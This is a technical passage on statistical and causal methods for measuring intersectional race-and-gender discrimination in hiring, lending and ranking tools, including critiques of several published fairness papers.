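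An interaction can be positive when effects are measured as differences but negative when they are measured as ratios. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67 percent for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95 percent for those who only smoked and 4.5 percent for those with both exposures. Measured as a difference, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about three percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the joint effect is 41, less than the product of the separate ratios, 53.

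VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both differences and ratios, but they think differences matter more for public health because they show how many people are affected. They imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in patients with one genotype and from 4 to 10 percent in those with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but giving all the doses to the first group would cure three extra people, while giving them to the second would cure six.

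The argument only partly applies to hiring. With the 60/30/30/15 tool, removing the race penalty would lead to 30 more acceptances per 100 Black men but only 15 more per 100 Black women. Starting with the men would therefore help the most people, but someone who cared most about the worst-off group might not start there. The four-fifths rule is also a reason to use ratios in hiring, because it compares groups' selection rates by their ratio.

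But ratios also have a defect, because the answer depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The same tool rejects 40, 70, 70 and 85 percent of the four groups. Race and gender each multiply the rejection rate by 1.75, so without an interaction they would together multiply it by about 3.1, but the actual figure is 2.1. Ratios therefore show an interaction in the rejections even though they showed none in the acceptances. With differences, switching from acceptances to rejections only changes the sign of the interaction.

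A cut-off can also create an interaction in a model's decisions when its scores have none. If both R·G terms are removed from the running example's equations, race and gender each lower the expected score by ten points, and the two penalties add. With the cut-off at 80, the acceptance rates are 60, 50, 50 and 40 percent, and the contrast is zero. With the cut-off at 130, the tool accepts ten percent of white men and nobody else, and the contrast is +10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues put their interaction terms in the equations for scores and mediators, so the size of a term doesn't determine the size of the interaction in acceptance rates.

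These choices matter less when race has an effect among women but none among men. The difference among men is then zero and the ratio is one, whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections, so all of these measures will differ between men and women.

### Splitting a joint disparity

Health researchers often report the interaction contrast as a share of the whole gap. The epidemiologist John Jackson developed this method with David Williams and Tyler VanderWeele in 2016, and defended it the next year against the criticism that it was at odds with intersectionality. In the terms used by Jackson (2017), in *Explaining intersectionality through description, counterfactual thinking, and mediation analysis*, the joint disparity is the difference between the doubly disadvantaged group and the group with neither disadvantage. It has three parts:

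joint disparity = (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀) + I

The first two parts are the "referent" disparities, each measured among people who lack the other disadvantage. The third part, the interaction contrast, is the "excess intersectional disparity". In the running example, −40 = −10 − 10 − 20, so the racial disparity among men accounts for a quarter of the gap, the gender disparity among white applicants for another quarter, and the excess disparity for half.

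The formula is the same as for a causal interaction, but Jackson says the original study did not treat race as a cause. The study used race to stand for the legacy of slavery, segregation and continuing discrimination, and described how outcomes were distributed. Jackson does think that calling a difference a disparity involves a loose counterfactual, because it implies that the difference was avoidable and that one can imagine a world without it.

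In a long-running US survey, Black men from poorer homes earned about 25 percent less than white men from better-off homes, a gap of 0.29 in log wages. The referent disparities for race and for childhood poverty were 0.16 each, and the excess was indistinguishable from zero. But for unemployment, the excess made up almost 40 percent of the joint disparity.

The choice of scale matters here too, because effects that add in logarithms multiply in dollars. For every $100 that white men from better-off homes typically earned, the two groups with one disadvantage each earned about $85, and the group with both earned about $75. Taken at face value, the same estimates therefore show a joint loss of $25, which is less than the $30 sum of the separate losses.

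Jackson also estimated how the wage gaps would change if all four groups had the same distribution of scores on an aptitude test used by the US military. The joint disparity fell from 0.29 to 0.21, and the excess stayed close to zero. This step does make a causal claim, but about test scores rather than race. The claim holds only if the study measured everything that affects both scores and wages. Jackson adds that the imagined intervention is vague because there are probably several ways to raise test scores.

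Jackson treats a positive excess as a clear sign that intersectional processes contribute to the gap. An excess of zero does not rule them out, because racism and poverty could take quite different forms in combination and still add up numerically. However, an excess that is positive on one scale may be zero or negative on another, so the first claim needs qualification.

The size of the excess does not show which group is worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* applied an additive breakdown to census records of 10.7 million people. It found that 19.8 percent of indigenous women with disabilities had no social security, compared with the 18.2 percent expected from adding the separate penalties. But the rate was higher for indigenous men with disabilities, at 22.1 percent. *Adherence to Mediterranean diet and physical activity practice in general population*, another recent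 study, uses the same method to compare diet and exercise by sex and economic difficulty.

*When social identities intersect* found a large negative excess for stunted growth among children in India. Compared with higher-caste Hindu children, the relative risk was 0.16 higher for being Muslim alone, 0.17 higher for belonging to a Scheduled Caste alone (the castes once called untouchable), and 0.17 higher for both together. The excess was therefore 0.17 − (0.16 + 0.17) = −0.16. Children with both disadvantages were still clearly worse off than higher-caste Hindus, but hardly worse off than children with only one.

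### Changing one attribute or both

An interaction contrast computed from records can also wrongly suggest that both attributes are causes when only one is. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, distinguishes two ideas that researchers often confuse. Interaction is present when the effect of intervening on both attributes differs from the combination of their two separate effects. Effect modification involves only one intervention, whose effect varies between groups that already differ in some other way.

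VanderWeele gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure whose effect depends on a patient's genes. If the same genes influence hair colour, the drug's effect will differ between people with different hair colours. Hair colour is then an effect modifier, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect, so there is no interaction between the drug and hair colour.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose recruiters in one city accept 60 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and recruiters in another accept 60 percent of both. None of them pays any attention to race. Three quarters of Black applicants live in the first city and three quarters of white applicants in the second. The acceptance rates are then:

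| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 50% |
| Black | 60% | 30% |

The contrast is 30 − 60 − 50 + 60 = −20 points, the same as in the running example. A researcher who swapped men's and women's names on real applications would find that being a woman costs Black applicants 30 points and white applicants ten. That is effect modification. If the researcher also swapped names that signal race, nothing would change, because what matters is the city. (Someone who counts the history that led Black families to settle in the first city as part of the effect of race could still call this an interaction.)

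The reverse is also possible, but only by coincidence. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a diet drug works better when children also exercise. But eating a lot of sugar makes children both heavier and more active, so the children who exercise most are those who eat a lot of it. If these influences cancel out, the drug will seem to work equally well in active and inactive children.

An experiment that randomises only the gender on an application can show effect modification, such as a larger gender penalty for Black applicants. To show that race and gender interact, it must also randomise race, or measure everything that affects the outcome and differs by race without being caused by it. VanderWeele points out that the product term in a regression may measure interaction, effect modification, both or neither. In the running example, interaction and effect modification coincide because,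 by assumption, nothing else in the model causes race or gender.

### Does fairness for each attribute carry over to the pair?

The average effects of race and gender can both be zero even when a tool is unfair to particular combinations of the two, so auditors cannot rely on checking the average effect of one attribute at a time. The gerrymandered tool accepts 30 percent of white men and Black women, and 70 percent of Black men and white women. Setting everyone's race to Black or to white gives an acceptance rate of 50 percent, and the same holds for gender, so each attribute has an average effect of zero. Even the joint effect of changing white men into Black women is zero. Yet changing race from white to Black raises men's chances by 40 points and lowers women's by 40, so the contrast (the effect for women minus the effect for men) is −80 points.

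Counterfactual fairness is stricter because it applies to individuals. Since the tool accepts 30 percent of white men and 70 percent of Black men, changing race must change the decision for at least 40 of every 100 men. The tool is therefore not counterfactually fair even with respect to race alone.

More generally, counterfactual fairness does carry over. Let Ŷ(r, g, u) be the decision about a person with race r, gender g and unobserved factors u. Suppose changing race never alters the decision, whatever the gender and unobserved factors, and changing gender never alters it, whatever the race and unobserved factors. Then

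Ŷ(1, 1, u) = Ŷ(0, 1, u) = Ŷ(0, 0, u)

The first step changes a Black woman's race and the second changes her gender, and neither alters the decision. More attributes require more steps.

Kusner and colleagues state their definition in probabilities, but the argument still holds for a tool that follows fixed rules. With such a tool, a person's record determines the actual decision, so the probability on one side of their formula is 0 or 1. The other side can equal it only if the counterfactual decision is the same for every value of the unobserved factors that fits the record.

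Fairness must hold at every combination of attributes for the same unobserved factors, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The tool would accept the Black woman with a score of 47 only if both her race and her gender changed. An auditor who changed one attribute at a time from her actual race and gender would therefore conclude that the tool had treated her fairly. The unfairness appears at the second change, because the tool would reject a white woman who shares her unobserved factors but accept a white man who does. An auditor could find it by testing real white applicants with those same factors, if there are any.

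Testing attributes separately can therefore give different results from testing them together. To find multiple discrimination, Alvarez and Ruggieri run a test on each of two attributes and keep the people identified by both tests. To find intersectional discrimination, they run one test on the combined attribute. In the running example, with exact counterfactuals, the first procedure would identify 30 Black women. The second would identify 40, including the ten whose outcome changes only if both attributes change.

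Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, seem to contradict the argument that individual fairness carries over from single attributes to their combinations. They call an algorithm individually fair toward an attribute if it gives the same output for any two people who differ only in that attribute. They claim that an algorithm can meet this standard for each of two attributes and fail it for the pair. Their example has 680 training records in four groups, one for each combination of the two attributes. The outcome is favourable for 90 of 100 people in each of two groups that differ in both attributes, and for 180 of 240 in each of the other two, the same diagonal pattern as the gerrymandered rates. For either attribute alone, the figure is 270 of 340, or 79 percent, at both values.

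Ceragioli and Primiero count the algorithm in their example as fair for a single attribute because they leave the second attribute out of the description when checking the first, which averages over it. If the second attribute is held fixed, as in the argument above, two people who differ only in the first have chances of 90 and 75 percent, so on a literal reading of the definition the algorithm already fails for a single attribute. The example shows that fairness in average rates doesn't guarantee fairness for the pair of attributes, which is Kearns and colleagues' point about gerrymandering in a different notation.

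Ceragioli and Primiero say the failure extends to more elaborate definitions of individual fairness, and they cite Kusner and colleagues' paper. But Ceragioli and Primiero's example doesn't show this for counterfactual fairness, which they leave for later work.

Their solution is a rule for deciding when adding a protected attribute to a person's description leaves the predicted probability unchanged. The causal diagram must have no arrow directly linking the attribute and the outcome, and the facts already in the description must block every indirect path between them. Suppose age affects both marital status and a bank's loan decisions, and nothing else connects the two. Once the bank knows an applicant's age, learning that she is married doesn't change the prediction. To check a pair of attributes, one adds the second to a description that already includes the first, which still means holding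 the first fixed.

This rule is still weaker than counterfactual fairness. If gender affects hiring only through experience, and the employer has recorded each applicant's experience, then experience blocks the path and the tool passes. Counterfactual fairness would generally rule out the same tool, because a woman would have had different experience if she had been a man.

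## Can group statistics show what kind of discrimination is at work?

In the running example, half of the 40-point gap between white men and Black women comes from the combination of race and gender. An employer who wanted to close the gap would also need to know where it arises. The hiring decision itself could be biased, or it could rely on something biased, such as a test. In general, the employer cannot tell which is the case from any statistic calculated from its records.

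### A biased test and a biased manager

Suppose the records list each applicant's race, gender, test result (pass or fail) and hiring decision. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 60 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 20 Black women passed. The employer hired everyone who passed and nobody who failed.

Let U stand for everything else that affects an applicant's prospects. It is a whole number from 1 to 100, and each value occurs once in each group. As before, R is 1 for a Black applicant and G is 1 for a woman. Define a limit for each group:

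c = 60 − 10R − 10G − 20R·G

If the test is biased, the equations for the test result T and the hiring decision H are:

T = 1 if U ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

H = T

The manager looks only at the test result. If the manager is biased, the equations are:

H = 1 if U ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

T = H

This manager decides first, taking race and gender into account, and then fills in a test result to match.

An applicant with a given race, gender and U has the same test result and the same decision in both cases, so the two sets of records are identical. Every group statistic is therefore the same, including the interaction contrast. Recording how well each applicant would do the job wouldn't help distinguish the cases if performance depends on race, gender and U in the same way in both, because the error rates would also match.

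The causal effects are very different. If the test is biased, changing a Black woman's race and gender while keeping her test result fixed doesn't change the decision, so the direct effect is zero and the whole 40-point loss passes through the test. If the manager is biased, the test result doesn't affect the decision, so it isn't a mediator and the whole loss is direct. Changing every test result to a pass would get all 400 applicants hired if the test is biased, but only 180 if the manager is biased.

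The records don't show where the interaction comes from either. Suppose the test passes 60 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 40 Black women, so the two penalties add. The manager then rejects half of the Black women who passed and changes their results to fails. The final records are the same as before, but half of the Black women's loss is now direct, and that half contains the entire interaction.

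The argument also works for a test with many possible scores. For any score t and decision h,

P(t | r, g) × P(h | t, r, g) = P(h | r, g) × P(t | h, r, g)

because both sides equal the probability of that score and that decision together. The left side describes a process in which the score comes first, and the right side one in which the decision comes first. A manager who knew how scores were distributed within each group could therefore always write scores that fit the decisions.

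An auditor could still find out what happened by gathering evidence that is not in the records, for example by checking when someone marked the tests, having them marked again, or sending in applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

### General results

Fairness researchers call a criterion observational if it depends only on how the recorded variables are distributed. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, described two situations that seem quite different morally but produce the same data, so any observational criterion gives the same result for both.

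In one lending scenario, a protected attribute A is either 1 or −1, and people either repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = −1). People with A = 1 repay 88 percent of the time and people with A = −1 repay 12 percent of the time. A person's financial activity equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score adds A to financial activity, so it rates people higher or lower according to their group.

In the other situation, the attribute is correlated with income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is income itself. Hardt and colleagues gave income the same distribution as the score in the first situation. Among people with A = 1, for instance, both are centred on 2 for those who repay and on 0 for those who default. The attribute, the outcome and the best score therefore have the same joint distribution in both situations.

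The best score violates equalised odds in both cases, although one score profiles people by group and the other uses only their income. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to drop the attribute from the score in the profiling case, but in the income case it would have to subtract the attribute from income, which introduces an adjustment by group. Hardt and colleagues concluded that checking a score against an observational criterion can't prove whether the score is fair. They recommended using such criteria to find possible problems to investigate further.

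In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) describe the difference in causal terms. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute affects it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the employer's test fairly measures job skills, it is a resolving variable. A decision that depends only on the test then shows no unresolved discrimination, but a biased manager's decision does. If the test has nothing to do with the job, both decisions show unresolved discrimination.

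Kilbertus and colleagues used the two lending structures to prove that no observational criterion can always determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds. Both results hold even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

The data can still sometimes reveal enough of the causal diagram to answer the question if every statistical independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the diagram, an assumption called faithfulness. But Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this assumption easily fails for predictors. It fails in the hiring example because the test result and the decision always agree. Once an auditor knows one of them, race and gender don't help predict the other, whichever came first.

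*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three rungs of Pearl's ladder (observations, interventions and counterfactuals). For any causal model, another model produces the same observations but gives different results for some intervention. For almost any model, another matches it on all observations and interventions but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

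One example uses two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, to build two models of a drug. In the first model, U₁ decides whether a patient takes the drug (X = U₁) and U₂ decides whether the patient recovers (Y = U₂), so the drug has no effect. In the second, patients take the drug when the coins match. They recover if U₁ is 1, or if U₁ is 0, U₂ is 1 and they take the drug. The second case never occurs naturally, because patients whose coins differ don't take the drug. In the records from both models, half of the patients who took the drug recovered, and so did half of those who didn't. But if a doctor gave everyone the drug, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

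Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but it requires combining data with assumptions about how they arose. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes assumptions based on expert knowledge from those that researchers defend by arguing that they exclude only a negligible share of possible models. In the hiring example, the necessary assumption is that the test came before the decision, which someone who knows the company could confirm.

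### Kanubala and Valera's experiment

In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested whether the usual metrics for combined groups can distinguish between harm that comes from a combination of attributes and harm that adds up across them. They used artificial data, where they knew what bias was present.

Their definitions use three quantities: the gender effect (the difference in approval rates between women and men), the race effect (the difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants), and the interaction contrast. Discrimination is "multiple" if the gender and race effects are both nonzero and the contrast is zero, and "intersectional" if the contrast is nonzero and both effects are zero.

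They then generated five sets of 10,000 loan applications. Race and gender were independent coin flips, and each application included education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. A bias term shifted the approval threshold according to the applicant's gender, race or combination of the two.

| Dataset | Strength of bias (gender, race, both together) | Effects required by the definition |
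|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Single-axis | 2.00, 0, 0 | Gender or race, but not both |
| Multiple | 0.85, 0.90, 0 | Gender and race |
| Intersectional | 0, 0, 2.00 | Interaction only |
| Compounded | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 | Gender, race and interaction |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the loan decisions. Demographic disparity is one minus the worst-group ratio. Slift compares approval rates between pairs of combined groups, as differential fairness does, and elift compares each group's rate with the overall rate. The fourth metric is Kearns and colleagues' subgroup measure. All four were near zero for the dataset without bias. They were higher for single-axis bias and rose further for intersectional, multiple and compounded bias, in that order.

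Every metric rose steadily when the researchers gradually strengthened the additive bias, and also when they strengthened only the interaction. They also trained a logistic regression model on three quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the rest. The model was about 94 percent accurate on every dataset. Some metrics were above zero even for the dataset without bias. For multiple and compounded bias, most metrics were higher for the model's predictions than for the original decisions.

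Kanubala and Valera concluded that existing metrics are more sensitive to additive bias than to interactions and cannot distinguish the two. They called for methods that separate the causes of a disparity.

### What the experiment supports

The dataset labelled "intersectional" probably doesn't meet the definition of intersectional discrimination. Its bias term affects only Black women. Suppose such a term reduces their approval rate from 60 to 20 percent and leaves every other group at 60. The overall rates for women and for Black applicants then both fall to 40 percent. Both single-attribute effects are now −20 points, so by Kanubala and Valera's definitions this is compounded discrimination.

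With four groups of equal size, the single-attribute effects can both be zero only if Black women have the same approval rate as white men, and Black men the same rate as white women. The gerrymandered tool has this pattern. The definition therefore excludes the situation Crenshaw described, in which Black women fare worse than everyone else. It also excludes one of the paper's own examples, a study in which women with Turkish names received fewer job interviews than women with German-sounding names, and even fewer if they wore a headscarf. Ethnicity had an effect without the headscarf, so the discrimination did not come from an interaction alone.

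The dataset for multiple discrimination has a related problem. The definition requires the effects to add up as probabilities, but the researchers added the bias terms to a threshold, which doesn't guarantee that. For example, suppose race and gender each lower the log-odds of approval by 1, starting from a 50 percent chance. The approval rate is then 27 percent with either penalty and 12 percent with both, so the interaction contrast is +8 points instead of the zero the definition requires. The departure from zero in the actual data may be smaller, but the paper doesn't report the measured effects.

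The metrics' ranking of the datasets is also hard to interpret. For Black women applicants, the bias strengths add up to 2.00 in the single-axis and intersectional datasets, 1.75 in the multiple dataset and 3.08 in the compounded one. If the approval threshold were the only source of bias, the multiple dataset should show the least bias of the four on a metric that compares the best-off and worst-off groups, but it showed the second most. The equations also let race and gender affect education, income and the loan itself. The paper doesn't list the strengths of these effects, which could explain the difference. Chance could also play a part, because the researchers generated each dataset only once.

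Finally, the researchers rescaled the published scores, setting each metric's lowest value across the five datasets to 0 and its highest to 1. Raw values of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20 would become 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A score of 0 for the dataset without bias therefore shows only that no other dataset scored lower, not that the metric avoids false alarms. Where a metric was above 0 for the model's predictions on that dataset, some biased dataset must have had a lower raw value. Raw values are also needed to support the claim that the model amplified bias, since a higher bar on one rescaled chart than on another doesn't establish it.

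The experiment therefore doesn't show that the metrics are less sensitive to interactions than to additive bias. The metrics rise steadily as interactions get stronger, which counts against the paper's statement that they are "largely insensitive" to them. But the central finding, that the metrics mix different kinds of disparity, is correct because it follows from their formulas. For example, one tool might accept 60, 40, 40 and 20 percent of the four groups, and another 60, 60, 60 and 20 percent. In the first, the penalty for Black women is exactly the sum of the penalties for the two middle groups, while the second penalises only Black women. The largest gap, the worst-group ratio and ε are the same for both tools.

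An auditor can tell these two tools apart without a causal model, because the interaction contrast, calculated from each tool's four acceptance rates, is 0 for one and −40 points for the other. The contrast still depends on the choice of scale. The auditor needs a causal model to find out whether race and gender caused the differences, and through which pathways.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

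Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, developed a general method for dividing a gap in acceptance rates by causal pathway. They show why it is needed with two models of university admissions that both produce a 14-point gap between men and women. In the first, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments, which admit 80 percent of applicants. The rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10 percent. Gender plays no part in the admission decision, but the university admits 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women. In the second, the choice of department makes no difference, but gender affects the decision, and the university admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women.

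This example shows that the size of the gap alone can't identify the route. It proves less than the examples of the biased test and the biased manager, because the models match only in the size of the gap, and admission rates for each department would quickly show which model was right.

The method sorts the recorded variables into four sets: the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators M, and the confounders Z, which are associated with the attribute but not affected by it. Plečko and Bareinboim call this the standard fairness model. It assumes there are no unrecorded confounders, but the analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within each set affect one another.

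Let A be 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other group. Write Y(a, M(b)) for the outcome if the attribute were a and the mediators had the values they would have had if the attribute were b. Then

gap = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

direct effect = P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, M(0)) = 1)

indirect effect = P(Y(1, M(1)) = 1) − P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1)

spurious effect = gap − direct effect − indirect effect

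The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes and the mediators stay fixed. The indirect effect is the further change in the outcome when the mediators change too. The rest of the difference between groups is the spurious effect, which comes from confounders. For example, one group might have lower incomes partly because its members in the data are younger.

If the analyst has sorted the variables correctly, each part can be calculated from ordinary records. The direct effect is

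Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, z, m) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, z, m)] × P(m | A = 0, z) × P(z)

summed over all values of z and m. The formula compares people from the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, then averages the differences.

This formula always gives a direct effect of zero when applied to the hiring records with the test as a mediator, because everyone who passed the test got the job and everyone who failed did not. Zero is correct if the test is biased, but completely wrong if the manager is biased, because then the test result shouldn't have been among the mediators, and we can't detect that mistake from the formula.

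Direct, indirect and spurious effects can also offset one another. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the method to records of 466,566 home loans in Washington State. Acceptance rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points. But the researchers estimated a direct effect of 3.0 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, largely offset by an indirect effect of 0.9 points and a spurious effect of 1.7 points in the other direction. The only mediators were income and loan amount, so the "direct" effect includes any effect through other factors, such as credit history.

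### Gender and income

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built a tool that calculates these effects and has a language model write up the results. They demonstrated it on US census data, using the gap between women and men in the probability of earning $50,000 or less. They analysed the data twice, with a different set of variables each time.

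| | Education as confounder, working hours as mediator | Household relationship and native country as confounders, working hours and occupation as mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Indirect effect | part of the remaining 3 points | 1.0 points |
| Spurious effect | part of the remaining 3 points | 16.8 points |

One analysis attributes most of the gap to a direct effect of gender. The other attributes 97 percent of it to confounding, and Berarducci and colleagues say that it shows "no substantial discrimination". (The gap itself shouldn't depend on the other variables, and the paper doesn't explain why it changed.)

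The contradiction comes mainly from the household relationship variable, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A person's gender largely determines which of these applies, so the variable violates Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement that the attribute not affect a confounder. The data also contain almost no female husbands or male wives, so there is hardly anyone to compare within these two categories. If relationship were treated as a mediator instead, nearly all of the 17 points would belong to the total effect of gender, because the only other confounder, native country, contributes almost nothing.

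The classification of education is also doubtful. Gender can affect how much education a person gets, but not the reverse, and Plečko and Bareinboim give educational level as an example of a mediator. Any large spurious effect of gender is a reason to recheck the diagram, since few things influence both a person's gender and their income.

### Adding a second attribute

Such analyses usually examine one protected attribute and treat any others as confounders. Kohankhaki and colleagues treat sex this way when they study race, and so do Plečko and Bareinboim in an example about predicting reoffending. The formulas then average the effect of race over men and women, so opposite effects can cancel out, as they do for the gerrymandered tool. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the effect of race separately for men and women.

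Another solution is to treat race and gender as a single attribute with four values and compare each group with white men. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in the published edition of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, include an appendix on attributes with more than two values. For the original hiring tool, where experience is the mediator and nothing confounds the effects, the results in percentage points are:

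| Compared with white men | Direct effect | Indirect effect, through experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| White women | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Black women | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Interaction contrast | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The last row shows that half of the extra harm to Black women comes from the tool's scoring and half from their lack of experience. Removing the tool's direct use of race and gender would eliminate only the first half. The acceptance rates alone are enough to calculate the −20 in the corner of the table, but not the two figures to its left.

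The split is this simple because direct and indirect effects add up in the running example. They may not if the tool values experience differently for different groups. Suppose it accepts 60 percent of white men and 20 percent of Black women. Black women's rate would be 40 percent if the tool scored them as if they were white men, and 50 percent if they had white men's experience but the tool still scored them as Black women. Starting from white men, changing the scoring first lowers the rate from 60 to 50, so the direct effect is −10 points and the indirect effect is −30. Changing experience first lowers the rate from 60 to 40, which makes both effects −20. Neither order is more correct, so an auditor who reports only one could halve or double the tool's apparent contribution by choosing between them.

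## How is a ranking made fair with a causal model of race and gender?

Yang and colleagues use a causal model to produce a corrected ranking, which an employer can use to decide whom to interview first. Splitting a gap into direct and indirect parts does not provide such a ranking. They estimate the score each applicant would have had if everyone had belonged to the same combination of race and gender, then sort applicants by that score. Yongkai Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018) had earlier used a causal method to look for discrimination in ranked data, but they did not consider combinations of attributes.

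### Correcting the scores

With one mediator, X, and a score, Y, the method needs two equations of the same form as those in the running example:

X = a₀ + a₁G + a₂R + a₃R·G + U₁

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃R + b₄R·G + U₂

The analyst draws the causal diagram in advance and estimates the coefficients, including those of the product terms, from the records.

The analyst then picks a reference group, calculates what everyone would have scored as a member of it, and sorts people by the result. Yang and colleagues use the most disadvantaged group, such as Black women. They add that using any other fixed group, or each person's average score across all the groups, would also give a fair ranking.

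Their formal definition adapts counterfactual fairness to rankings. A ranking τ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every other combination of attributes a′ and every rank k,

P(τ(Y[A←a]) = k | X = x, A = a) = P(τ(Y[A←a′]) = k | X = x, A = a)

A person's chance of landing in any given place must be the same as it would have been with a different race, gender or both. The method achieves this because a corrected score depends only on things that stay the same when race and gender change. Yang and colleagues' proof requires the causal model to be correct. Among other things, no unrecorded factor may affect both the mediator and the score, which is part of the assumption called sequential ignorability.

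A rank also depends on who else applied. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, notes that the original definition was never meant for predictions that combine information from several people. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by correcting each person's score separately and comparing people only at the end.

### Which mediators are legitimate?

Before correcting scores, someone must decide whether the mediator X is resolving, meaning a legitimate basis for the decision. If it is, the analyst keeps each person's actual value of X and changes race and gender only in the equation for the score. If it isn't, the analyst first recalculates X for the reference group. Yang and colleagues also allow a mediator to be resolving for one attribute but not the other, in which case the analyst recalculates X by changing only the attribute for which it isn't resolving.

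The running example shows how much depends on this decision. The hiring tool rejected a Black woman with four years of experience and a score of 47, and its cut-off is 80. With white men as the reference group, her corrected figures are:

| Experience is resolving for | Years of experience used | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 6 | 87 |
| Gender only | 6 | 87 |
| Race only | 5 | 77 |
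| Both attributes | 4 | 67 |

She has two years less experience than she would have had as a white man. In the equations, being Black accounts for one of those years, and the R·G term, which applies only to Black women, accounts for the other. Changing either her race or her gender sets that term to zero. Treating experience as legitimate with respect to gender therefore doesn't lower her score, but treating it as legitimate with respect to race lowers her score by ten points, and she doesn't get the job.

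Resolving mediators are a simple case of path-specific fairness. The computer scientist Silvia Chiappa developed this definition from Pearl's work on effects along particular causal paths. The modeller classifies each path from the attribute to the decision as admissible or inadmissible, and the attribute must have no effect along the inadmissible ones. For instance, an employer might accept the path from gender through lifting ability but reject the one through the wording of references. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible, whereas counterfactual fairness rules out every path from the attribute to the decision.

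An employer could abuse that freedom by declaring every convenient mediator legitimate. Yang and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat a mediator as resolving, because doing so assumes that the world is already less unfair.

### The moving company

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 simulated applicants to a moving company. About 40 percent were white men, 23 percent Black men, 23 percent white women and 14 percent Black women. Each point of lifting ability added 0.8 to an applicant's score. Being a woman lowered lifting ability by 1 point and directly lowered the score by 0.12. Being Black directly lowered the score by 0.08 and had no effect on lifting ability.

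Suppose the analyst moves a white man to the reference group of Black women. If lifting ability is resolving, he loses 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. If it isn't, he also loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 through the lifting ability he would have lacked, which makes 1.00 in total. The changes for all four groups are:

| | Lifting ability resolving | Lifting ability not resolving |
|---|---|---|
| White men | −0.20 | −1.00 |
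| Black men | −0.12 | −0.92 |
| White women | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Black women | 0 | 0 |

In the uncorrected ranking, white men took 62 to 64 percent of the top places, Black men 27 to 28 percent, white women 6 percent and Black women 3 to 9 percent, depending on whether the cutoff was 50, 100 or 200. Yang and colleagues then corrected the ranking, treating lifting ability as resolving, which means that differences in it count as legitimate. White men's share of the top places fell to slightly more than their share of applicants, and Black men's share rose to 1.5 times their share of applicants. Women remained underrepresented, as expected under that assumption. The original scores of the top applicants added up to at most 1 percent less than in the uncorrected ranking.

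The figure for Black men is puzzling. Race doesn't affect lifting ability in this simulation, so once the direct penalty is gone, Black men and white men should reach the top at about the same rate. The paper doesn't explain why the correction overshot.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation can't show whether the method finds harm specific to Black women. The published weights include no interaction term, so the penalty for Black women is exactly the sum of the penalties for race and gender. The simulation can show that the method removes these two additive penalties, but a version without the product terms would have done just as well.

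In the running example, those terms do matter. The average scores are 89.5 for white men, 79.5 for both Black men and white women, and 49.5 for Black women. The best-fitting equation without a product term predicts 94.5, 74.5, 74.5 and 54.5. An analyst who used it to correct the scores would leave Black women ten points behind Black men and white women on average. (It would leave white men ten points behind them too.)

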